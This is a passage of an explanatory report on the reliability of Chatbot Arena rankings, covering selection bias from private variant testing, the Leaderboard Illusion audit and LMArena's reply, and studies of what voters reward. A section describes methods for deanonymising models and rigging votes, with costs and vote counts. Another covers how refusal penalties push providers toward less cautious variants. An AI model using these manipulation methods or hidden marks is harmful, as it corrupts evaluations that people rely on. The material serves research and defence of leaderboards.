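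All of this assumes that the provider releases the winning variant. If it publishes the winner's score but releases a variant of average strength, readers will overestimate the released model by the full 42 points. Collecting new votes on the winner would hardly help, because the winner is not the model that was released. This is why the Llama 4 case was more serious than ordinary selection.

The calculation also assumes that the provider prepared all its variants before the first vote. A provider that tests one batch and uses the results to train the next may gain more than the best-of-27 figure, because it is changing its models to suit the voters as well as choosing among them.

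### What outsiders can infer from a published score

An outsider who wants to correct a published score needs to know how many variants the provider tested and how similar they were, but normally knows neither. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore asked how many hidden variants a provider could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being convincing.

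Yang and Chen's answer depends on whether chance tends to raise the variants' scores together. On a fixed benchmark, all variants answer the same questions, so an unusually favourable set of questions tends to help all of them. A family of 27 similar variants then offers fewer than 27 independent chances of an unusually high score. In the cases they examined, 27 variants required the same threshold of evidence as 5 to 19 independent ones. Their method produces a curve rather than a single correction, showing how many hidden variants a lead could withstand at different levels of correlation. For example, a lead might remain convincing with up to 17 hidden variants if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve does not show how many variants the provider actually tested.

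The correlation also depends on how the developer made the variants. In model families that Yang and Chen trained themselves, variants made by ordinary fine-tuning on examples had median correlations between 0.42 and 0.58 on the combined score. Variants tuned directly on preferences between pairs of answers stayed much closer to the original model and had a median correlation of 0.81. These figures assume that the noise comes from the choice of individual questions. When they instead resampled one benchmark by whole subjects, the correlation in one family rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

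This discount probably applies much less to Arena. Each variant collects votes from different visitors on different prompts, so luck in one variant's votes has little effect on another's score. An error in the estimated strength of a shared opponent may raise or lower several variants' scores together, but it has little effect on which variant ranks first. Treating the noise as independent, as the tables above do, is therefore a better approximation for an arena than for a fixed benchmark.

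Bradley–Terry scores may also understate how clearly people would prefer one of a provider's variants to another. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted. Near-copies are alike in most ways, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Arena pairs unreleased variants only with public models, so a provider sees no direct votes between its variants. Correcting for similarity barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so it matters more to a provider choosing among its variants than to a reader comparing rival models.

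Selection bias can arise even if every company enters only one model, because the leader of any public ranking owes its place partly to luck. Xu and colleagues estimated this bias for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks on which they compared 173 entries. They drew 268 tasks at random 5,000 times, allowing repeats within each draw, and recorded how far the winner's score on each draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After averaging these differences and adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, they concluded that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 percentage points too high.

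That correction is small, but so were many of the gains in the top score. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated bias. Xu and colleagues placed 13 entries in a leading group that could not be reliably ranked using the benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, their correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

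Yang and Chen reached a similar conclusion about the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models on fixed tests. They checked 394 claims that one provider's model was better than the model ranked just below it, and 391 lacked statistical support even without any allowance for hidden variants. Sampling noise therefore already makes most neighbouring ranks on a crowded leaderboard uncertain, and private selection can change the conclusion only for the few leads large enough to look convincing.

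Arena could correct for private selection much more accurately than outsiders can, because it holds the votes for the discarded variants. It could resample those votes, pick the winner again each time, and measure how much the winner's score tends to exceed its strength. Outsiders would need at least the number of variants to estimate a correction. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask providers for this number and for a record showing that they fixed the set of candidates before seeing any results. A simpler alternative is to score the chosen model on independent data.

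### The 100-point and 11-point estimates

*The Leaderboard Illusion* used two simulations to show how much private testing could help a provider. The first plotted the expected highest score from a family of variants averaging 1,200 as the number of variants rose from 0 to 50. In the second, provider A tested several variants, published the best and finished ahead of provider B, which submitted one model from a family that was stronger on average.

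LMArena objected to the simulation of a single family. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, the original version showed a gain of 100 points after 20 variants, but generated no battles and did not use the Bradley–Terry model. It drew scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and plotted the highest, so the result depended entirely on the variance the researchers had chosen. The objection is sound, because the best of 20 draws averages 100 points above the mean only if the standard deviation is about 54 points, and halving the standard deviation would halve the gain.

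The revised text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a different procedure, which generates sample battles and estimates the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. This answers the complaint about the method, but a summary box now gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main discussion gives about 50 points from 20. These figures cannot come from the same curve, because the expected maximum rises with the number of variants. The 50-point figure is the one to use because it accompanies the description of the revised simulation. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. Singh, Nan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, presented the two-provider simulation and their live experiment in their NeurIPS slides instead.

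The revised simulation still depends on an assumption about how much the variants differ, and nobody outside the companies knows whether that assumption is right. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant played 3,000 battles, about 47 of the 50 points would come from real differences in what voters prefer and about 3 from luck. The simulation therefore shows that the winner would be well ahead of an average variant if the variants differed that much, but it doesn't show that the winner's published score is 50 points too high.

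LMArena's simulation started from real Arena data, but it also made an assumption, that all the variants were identical. This is the right way to measure selection bias, and it gives nearly the largest bias that luck can produce for a given number of variants and votes. But it cannot measure how much a provider gains from testing many different variants. When LMArena compared its 11 points with the paper's 100, it was comparing an estimate of the effect of luck with an estimate made up mostly of assumed differences between models.

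The mathematics supports LMArena's claim that luck adds far less than 100 points and that fresh votes eventually remove that gain. But a bias of 11 to 14 points can change ranks on a crowded leaderboard, and with 1,000 votes per variant it could reach 25, so the mathematics does not support calling the effect negligible, as *Feedback on Figure 7* does. LMArena also wrote that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". Large gains do have to come from variants that voters prefer, but a provider that chooses the best of 27 variants has not improved any of them. It releases a stronger model than the family's average because it had more candidates to choose from.

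The critics were right that the highest score is biased and that a provider who can test many variants has an advantage over one who tests a single model. Their two-provider simulation illustrates this advantage well, and accurate measurement would not remove it. Suppose two companies have equally good families of variants with a spread of 20 points. If one company tests 27 variants and releases the best, while the other releases one at random, the first will lead by about 38 points on average, even after unlimited fresh votes. The released models would really differ by that much, but the lead would be misleading evidence that the first company is better at building models.

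Fresh votes therefore can't resolve the complaint about unequal access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time, and publication of every score. With the same spread of 20 points, the best of three would be about 16 points stronger than average instead of 38. Publishing the discarded scores wouldn't change the winner's score, but it would show readers how many variants were tested and how much they differed, which they need to know to separate luck from preference.

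## Audit and live experiments: who tested how many variants, and Arena's reply

A provider's advantage from private testing depends on how many variants it tests, and in early 2025 neither the providers nor Arena published that number. Singh and colleagues tried to count the variants from outside for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper released in April 2025 that later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They also entered their own models, including two copies of the same one, to see how much the scores would differ.

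### Finding the hidden models

The audit draws on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, but its best-known finding is based on fewer than 6,000 battles. Most of the 2 million come from records that Arena had published or shared with Cohere, the Canadian AI company where eight of the paper's 13 authors worked. The audit used these records to track, for example, how prompt languages changed between April 2023 and January 2025. It took the number of battles for each released model from snapshots of the public leaderboard. Neither source covers private tests, because Arena apparently removes battles with unreleased models before it shares its data.

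Singh and colleagues wrote a program that visited Arena between January and March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The program asked both models in a battle who they were and, in one version of the question, who had trained them. It then asked a question with an obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the collection should not have affected the rankings.

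What a model says about who made it is weak evidence, as the guesses about gpt2-chatbot and Hunter Alpha showed. In the audit, several codenamed entries named OpenAI or Google as their maker but belonged to Arena, which was testing routers, programs that pass each prompt to another model. The researchers recognised these entries by their names and reassigned them. Other answers were more convincing because the models repeated them often. For example, the codenamed model gemini-test named Google as its maker 219 times.

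The collection also had gaps. At 150 battles a day, 5,864 battles take about 39 days, less than half of the three-month period. The count would miss any variant that Arena showed only on the other days.

### How many variants each provider tested

The audit attributes 56 codenamed models on Arena's main site to ten companies. In March, the researchers collected about 500 battles from Arena's separate ranking for models that read images, and these added another 19 models.

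| Provider | Codenamed models on the main site | Additional ones on the image ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |
| Unknown | 14 | 0 |

Meta's count could be too high, because responses from seven of its 27 models on the main site, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, identified the model as Llama only 18 times in total. It could also be too low, because anonymous-engine-1 is counted as unknown, although responses from the similarly named anonymous-engine-2 identified Meta as its maker. Meta's first place is fairly secure, since it would still have the most models on the main site even if all 14 unknown ones belonged to Google.

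The 27 variants were not necessarily all in battles at once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* places the tests in March 2025 alone, but its records show that two, frost and anonymous-engine-2, were already in battles in February. The timing also makes Meta look unusual, because the program ran when Meta was busiest, just before Llama 4 came out in early April. A company with no launch approaching would have had little to test.

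In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27. It said it had helped Cohere evaluate nine pre-release models since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies like xAI and OpenAI. That implies roughly three to five tests each for xAI and OpenAI. The audit found six for Cohere, three for OpenAI and one for xAI. LMArena's count covered about one more month, which may explain the difference, but the difference also fits the researchers' view that their counts are too low.

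Singh and colleagues suspected that the practice was older than their data. On November 14, 2024, a new Gemini model took first place. A new version of GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. They argued that a company could hardly take the lead twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once. This is plausible, but a company could also have finished two versions in quick succession and tested them one at a time.

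The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI in its abstract. The abstract attributes the 27 variants to "one provider", whose released model reached second place. The figures are the same as in April.

In their 2026 audit of other leaderboards, Yang and Chen used 27 as a realistic number of hidden variants because it was the only documented figure. They had no complete record of the candidates behind any entry they examined, so they could not verify that the provider had chosen any entry from a fixed set.

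The number of variants also matters for safety. Meta released only two Llama 4 models that April, so whatever visitors learned about most of the 27 variants was about models that never became products.

### Who appeared most often, and who received the data

The same 5,864 battles show how often Arena selected each model. On 31 January 2025 the program collected 152 battles. Two unreleased Google models, enigma and goblin, took part in 52 and 36 of them respectively. Between 34% and 58% of the battles collected that day therefore included at least one of the two, depending on how often Arena paired them with each other.

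Singh and colleagues compared providers by the largest share of a single day's battles that any of their models reached. Google and OpenAI both reached 34%, xAI 22% and Meta 18%. The start-up Reka and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI reached about 3%.

This measure is prone to selection bias, especially for providers with many models. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 44%. Reka's comes from 5 appearances in 151, with an interval of about 1% to 8%. Chance affects the exact figures but can't account for a difference this large.

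The researchers used the number of battles each provider's released models had played to estimate how much user data the provider had received. OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% of the total and Google's for 19.2%. All proprietary models together accounted for 61.4%, a figure that a caption in The Decoder mistakenly gave to OpenAI and Google alone. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download under terms set by the maker, accounted for 29.7%, and the 41 models with fully open-source licences accounted for 8.9%.

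The groups differ in size, which explains part of the gap. If the other 119 models were proprietary, each averaged about 0.52% of the battles, compared with 0.36% for each open-weight model and 0.22% for each open-source model.

Shares of battles probably understate the inequality in data because they leave out private tests, which the largest companies used most. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers also doesn't receive the prompts directly and may have to ask Arena for data. Arena's policy at the time let such developers request a fifth of their models' battles. Private testing raised Cohere's share of prompts, as measured on its own servers, from 5.9% with one variant in battles to 19.4% with three.

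Old prompts are useful to a developer because visitors often submit the same ones again. In a set of 197,217 short conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Some of these were probably greetings and popular riddles, which are of little use to a developer. But a company with a large sample of one month's prompts has already seen some of the prompts that will be used to test its models the next month. The paper's fine-tuning experiment suggests that models can learn from such data.

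*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that Arena had "silently deprecated" 205 of the 243 models by almost never selecting them, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The paper's breakdown by licence suggests that nearly 40 of the 205 were on the official list, leaving about 167 retired without an announcement. About 80% of proprietary models had become inactive, compared with 88% or 89% of open ones. Retirement can distort a ranking when visitors' interests change, because a retired model keeps a score based on old prompts. English, for instance, fell from 76% of prompts in April 2023 to 57% in January 2025, so a model that was good at other languages but retired early would rank too low. In its reply, LMArena did not contest the finding and promised to mark retired models clearly.

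### The Aya Vision experiment

In March 2025 the researchers tested the effect of multiple entries by running an experiment on Arena with Aya Vision, a family of Cohere models that read images as well as text. They entered two copies of the smaller version, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. They also entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists in Cohere's internal testing, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

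Singh and colleagues reported the four scores with their confidence intervals. The last two columns below are calculated from those intervals.

| Entries | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (+19/−23) | 1052 (+21/−22) | 17 | 15 | −13 to 47 |
| Different variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (+29/−25) | 1059 (+18/−23) | 38 | 17 | 4 to 72 |

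A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of a score, so each score of the smaller model has a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(10.7² + 11.0²) ≈ 15 points

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is 1.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time, so the result is unsurprising. The 38-point gap between the different variants is 2.2 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time. Voters probably preferred one of the larger variants, but the interval is so wide that the real difference could be anywhere from slight to very large.

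The second result deserves slightly less trust because the paper describes 1097 and 1059 as the "extreme ends" of the scores that the two variants obtained. If the researchers chose the moment when the scores were furthest apart, the usual test makes the gap look more convincing than it is.

LMArena objected that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the scores do not show "substantially different underlying performance". It quoted slightly different figures, 1069 and 1054, which make the gap less than one standard error. The objection is correct, because the two entries were the same model. But overlap is a poor test in general. The intervals for the two larger variants also overlap slightly, even though their scores differ by more than two standard errors.

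A gap within the noise still supports the argument about selection, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If Cohere had kept the copy that scored 1069 and withdrawn the other, it would have published a score 8.5 points above the average of the two, although neither copy was better. A large, clearly significant gap between identical models would have suggested a different problem, such as a fault in how Arena chose opponents or collected votes.

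One pair of copies can illustrate selection bias but can't measure its average size. For two identical entries with a standard error of 11 points, theory predicts that the higher score will be about 6 points too high on average. The 8.5 points in this case are consistent with that prediction, but 1 point or 20 would be too. The researchers entered only two copies because they did not want to take more of the volunteers' time.

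The two sides also defined a model's position differently. *The Leaderboard Illusion* sorts all models by score and counts four others between the copies and nine between the larger variants. Arena's official rank accounts for uncertainty, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. LMArena could therefore say there was no evidence that the copies would rank differently, even with four models between their scores.

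### Where the two sides disagree

LMArena answered the audit claim by claim. Some of its answers dispute what happened, while others use a different definition.

| Question | The audit's claim | The platform's reply | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could test several variants? | A few preferred providers | Any provider, as capacity allows | A fact: what providers knew and what Arena allowed |
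| Did Arena have an undisclosed policy? | Yes, it allowed many private variants | No, its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 | Mostly a definition: which rule counts as the policy |
| What share did open models have? | 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models | A definition: what "open" means |
| Did identical entries get different results? | They were 17 points and several places apart | Their intervals overlapped | A definition: what counts as a different result |
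| Why did some models appear more often? | Arena favoured large companies | Arena showed the best models more often, whoever made them | The reason for a pattern that both accept |

The dispute over open models comes mostly from the two sides using different categories. The audit's 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for open-source ones add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. Small differences in dates or licence classification could easily account for the remaining gap.

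Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models more than a year before the audit. But it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version did not. A provider could have read the policy and still not known that a competitor was testing dozens of variants.

The evidence suggests that some providers knew more than others about testing multiple variants, but it does not show that Arena refused anyone. Singh and colleagues learned that providers could do this in November 2024, when they asked Arena why Aya Expanse, an open-weight Cohere model, appeared so rarely. They found no private models from academic laboratories in their data and concluded that Arena had told only some providers about the option. Academic laboratories may also have had fewer models to test, and Arena let Cohere test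 several variants once Cohere tried.

The audit also does not establish why Arena showed some models so often. Large companies make many of the best models, so a rule that favours the best models will also favour large companies. To detect special treatment, the researchers would have had to compare models of similar rank and age from different companies, but they compared highest daily rates without matching models in this way. They did point out that Chiang and colleagues' 2024 paper on the platform had proposed a fairer rule, which would choose the pairs of models whose next vote reduces uncertainty the most. Showing popular models more often makes the site more enjoyable but leaves the other models' scores less precise.

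LMArena's first public statements, on X, did not address the main complaint. Arena said that it published a score only for the model a provider released, so providers could not simply report their best result. This rule does prevent a company from publishing the score of one variant and releasing another. But Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by the answer because a provider could still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model stating how many variants its maker had tested and what the others had scored.

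Arena's early objections also conflict with its later analysis. According to The Decoder, Arena complained that the paper's simulations unrealistically assumed that all variants were equally strong. Arena then made the same assumption in its own simulation, which produced the 11-point estimate. Its reply also challenged the fine-tuning result because it came from an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, without any human votes.

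Both sides had something to gain. Cohere competes with the companies the audit criticises, and its models had appeared less often than theirs. The paper discloses that its authors had submitted Cohere models and that this experience prompted the study. One author also worked at the Allen Institute for AI, another developer whose models Arena rarely showed. The others came from universities and had no such obvious stake. Arena needed the cooperation of the companies it ranked and was becoming a business that would later sell them evaluations.

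These interests are a reason to check the evidence rather than dismiss it. Anyone can recompute the data shares from Arena's published leaderboard files. The list of codenames is also public, and Singh and colleagues invited providers to correct mistakes in it. Outsiders can't check Arena's statement that it treated every request alike, because only Arena has the records of who asked and what they received.

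### Recognising models and manipulating votes

The audit's program identified Arena's anonymous models by asking them who they were. Arena can discard votes from such conversations, but a voter may also recognise a model by its writing. A voter who can do this reliably could vote for one company's models regardless of the quality of their answers.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google, UC Berkeley and three other universities, measured how easily voters could identify anonymous models and manipulate their rankings. The researchers collected sample answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified most models with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the leaderboard built from 1.7 million real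 votes. Raising the fifth-ranked model one place took 322 votes, and raising it to first took 3,127.

An attacker has to keep submitting prompts until the chosen model appears, so an attack takes more prompts than votes. In the simulation, reaching first place took about 206,000 prompts. Models near the bottom of the leaderboard were easier to move because they had fewer genuine votes. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if there were no defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Arena did have defences, and said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings in this way.

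*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting dishonestly in battles that don't include it. The Bradley–Terry model estimates all scores together, so if a close rival loses to a third model, the rival's score falls and the attacker's favourite may overtake it. This makes manipulation more efficient, because the attacker can use almost every battle instead of waiting for the favourite to appear.

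Methods for recognising models have since improved. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a language model to pick out one target's answers from a pool of 12 models. On prompts from Arena, when shown one answer from the target and one from another model, it chose correctly 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting words, the method that had worked well in 2025, was right only 71% of the time for GPT-4o. The earlier team had trained a separate classifier for each prompt. Cho and Kim's detector had to handle answers to prompts it had not seen, which is closer to ordinary use of the site.

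Cho and Kim report an average accuracy gain of 32%, but they compared their detector with the average of six older methods, including two that only measured the length of an answer. For GPT-4o on Arena prompts, the best older method was already correct 90% of the time, so the new one was barely better. Its advantage was larger on a second set of prompts, where it reached 89% against 73%. In simulated attacks, it needed about 19% fewer interactions than earlier methods. Voting against close competitors as well as for the target reduced the number by about 70%.

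Image models can also be identified from their output. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports a method that compares an unknown image with 30 images from each candidate model, all generated from the same prompt. Its first guess was correct 91% of the time.

These methods work less well for outsiders when the target is unreleased. They all need sample answers or images, which an attacker normally gets by using the model directly. An outsider would have to collect samples from a codenamed model slowly in battles, where Arena shows the codename only after a vote. A detector trained on the company's earlier models might help, but nobody in these studies tested one on an unreleased model.

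A provider can identify its own model's answers more easily. If it runs its own endpoint, it can record every answer the model gives, and could check whether one of the two answers in a battle matches its records. It could also train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. Singh and colleagues noted that Arena tells providers the codename and the date when testing begins, which could make identification easier. Anonymity therefore protects least against the provider, which benefits most from a high score. None of these studies presents evidence that a provider has used these methods, and Singh and colleagues lacked the raw votes needed to check.

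The team behind the 2025 attack told Arena about it in August 2024, five months before publishing, and helped improve its defences. Arena already used bot protection, limited how often people could vote and looked for suspicious users. It then began adding user accounts and more automated checks that visitors are human. These measures make an attack harder, because the attacker needs many accounts and must keep each one's activity low. They may also change who votes, since some people will leave rather than log in.

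The researchers also tested a way to detect dishonest voters by comparing their choices with those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random when their favourite model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Arena could catch the second group by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for voters who copied the errors, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, no defence is likely to stop a wealthy attacker who hires large numbers of real people to vote.

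## Studies of votes: what users reward and penalise

Most Arena votes presumably come from people with no interest in manipulating the ranking. Researchers have analysed samples of these votes to learn what voters like. The results matter for safety because a provider that releases the variant with the most wins also releases whatever behaviour helped it win.

### Refusals

The clearest evidence concerns models that decline to answer. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used the 49,938 battles, out of 57,477 Arena battles from before 2025, in which the visitor sent only one prompt. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request is illegal, immoral or unsafe. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or ability, for example when someone asks for today's gold price. In a disclaimer, the model mentions a concern or limitation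 but still attempts the task.

Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train and test a classifier, which was right about 88% of the test answers. It then sorted the nearly 100,000 answers in the battles:

| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
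| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, even after Pasch controlled for length and for which models were competing. Controlling for length matters because refusals tend to be short, and voters may dislike short answers. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate 9 points higher, perhaps because longer refusals often give reasons or suggest alternatives.

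Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *What's In My Human Feedback?* without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a program to find recurring differences between paired answers, then tested which differences predicted the vote. The strongest preference in the Arena data was against refusals. With answer length held constant, refusing was associated with a win rate 31 points lower. The researchers had removed most questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, and did not adjust for which model wrote each answer.

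This dislike of refusals isn't universal. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of human judgements used to train chatbots, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse than refusals. The difference may come from who the judges were, what they had been told to look for, or which prompts they saw.

Neither study proves that the refusal itself lost the votes, since the prompts that models refuse differ from other prompts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addressed this problem using the randomness in how chatbots generate text. Because the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one later, Kireyev could compare what users did next. The data came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of conversations from 2023. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users less likely to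 send another message, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

These users were chatting with one model and did not vote. Someone who leaves after a refusal may be annoyed, or may have wanted something harmful. But the study suggests that refusals themselves drive some users away, at least from some models.

### What the refusal penalty means for choosing a variant

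Pasch's averages can be used to estimate roughly how much refusals lower an Arena score. If a tie counts as half a win, an ordinary answer earned about 0.52 wins per battle and an ethical refusal about 0.29. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers. A variant that refused at that rate would score about 4 points lower than an otherwise identical variant that never refused. Pasch's regression, which also accounts for what the opponent did, implies a difference of about 6 points. At a refusal rate of 10%, the difference would be between 16 and 24 points.

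With 3,000 votes per variant, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily hide the points lost to an average refusal rate. The loss from a 10% refusal rate would often decide which variant came first. Votes therefore encourage providers to choose variants that refuse less, and they count most heavily against the most cautious variants.

Many of these refusals may have been unnecessary. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks for content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. The filter did not flag 70% of them, including requests for lighthearted jokes and help with cheating in video games. Voters were somewhat more tolerant of ethical refusals when the filter had flagged the prompt. These refusals won 11% of battles and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged prompts.

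Suppose a provider compares two variants. The first refuses flagged prompts as often as the average model in Pasch's data and answers everything else, while the second never refuses. Refusals of flagged prompts made up 0.8% of all answers, and each reduced a model's expected wins by about 0.18, so the second variant would score about one rating point higher. It would take around 120,000 votes per variant just to reduce the standard error to one point. With so small a difference, the provider would have little reason to abandon safety refusals to gain votes, but also couldn't tell from the votes if a variant had stopped refusing.

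The estimate is for Arena as a whole, and a strict model would lose more among people who often make risky requests. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used LMArena data to estimate how users choose between models. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

A provider that uses an AI model as the judge in its own tests may also get a different result from the arena's. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged battles that people had voted on. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among voters. Both AI judges still gave refusals more losses than wins, but a cautious variant could plausibly come first in an automated test and lose on the arena.

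### Length, formatting and tone

Voters also respond to how an answer looks and sounds. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ₁z₁ + … + γₖzₖ)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each z measures how the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ is that feature's weight in the votes. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the regression attributes some of those wins to length and gives the model a lower strength.

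The four original features are length and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Readers therefore now see scores already corrected for these features.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added emojis and five grades of tone, assigned by an AI model. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, about eight times the largest formatting coefficient. If the coefficient refers to a difference of one standard deviation, as is usual in such regressions, an answer that much longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 56% of the time. The tone coefficients were much smaller, from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, and emojis had almost no effect.

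Tone appears to matter more in the uncorrected win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These figures don't isolate the effect of cheerfulness, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. Very negative answers narrowly beat neutral ones, a result Arena attributed to prompts such as "Roast me".

After the correction for style and tone, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. This supports the view that Meta's experimental version ranked high partly because of its style and tone.

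Similar preferences appear in other arenas, though less consistently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found strong preferences for longer and more formatted answers, and its ranking also corrects for loading time. In *RSI Arena*, the length coefficient was 0.17 in the first round of voting, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 0.39 in the second.

The main counter-evidence comes from *The State of HUMAINE*, a study of 51 models by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. By June 2026, 23,707 people from the general population of the UK and the US had taken part. After Prolific adjusted for the strength of the models, an answer's odds of winning fell by about 4% for each standard deviation of extra length. Flattery raised the odds by 12%, compared with 28% for achieving the user's goal.

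Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that recruited participants give good judgements. AI models scored flattery and goal achievement. Prolific's participants also talked to both models and rated them on several qualities before their choice counted as a win, which may encourage more careful reading than a quick vote does. The difference from Arena could therefore come from the people, the procedure or the newer models.

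Arena acknowledges a further limitation of style control. Longer answers may win because they contain better explanations, in which case the correction removes some real quality along with the padding. The correction may also miss stylistic habits that nobody has measured. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, warns that a style-corrected rating "should not be read as pure skill".

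The correction also does little to help cautious models. It can adjust for the shortness of their refusals, but Pasch found that refusals still carried a large penalty after allowing for length, as did Movva and colleagues. The correction does not check whether an answer is true. LMArena's example of a negative tone is a reply to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The chatbot says that Sally has seven sisters, when the answer is one. The regression treats the reply as slightly dismissive and does not account for the mistake.

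### Who votes and what they ask

LMArena says its voters are unpaid volunteers who bring their own prompts, and argues that their interest makes their votes high in quality. It adds that they include experts whom labelling firms could not hire, but doesn't say how many. People who seek out a chatbot comparison site probably know more about AI than the average user of a released model, and may be more eager to test a model's limits.

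Older data give some idea of what users ask. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues found that about 280,000 of 1.5 million votes, or 19%, were on coding. About 86% of the battles in Pasch's original sample consisted of a single prompt and two answers. Problems that develop over a long conversation, such as a model gradually giving in to a persistent user, would rarely appear in such data.

LMArena says that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, and concludes that no model can prepare for what it will be asked. The repetition that Singh and colleagues found in Cohere's data casts doubt on that conclusion. Repeated prompts are also less useful for finding hazards, because a thousand votes on the same few riddles improve the estimate of a model's score but show little about how it behaves on other prompts.

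Harmful requests seem to be a small part of the traffic. Pasch found 796 ethical refusals of prompts flagged by the filter in 49,938 battles. Since one battle can contain two refusals, at least one model refused a flagged prompt in between 0.8% and 1.6% of battles. The share of battles with flagged prompts must be higher, because models answer some of them. These votes are several years old, and visitors' habits may have changed. Arena has since released 140,000 text conversations, which would allow a newer count.

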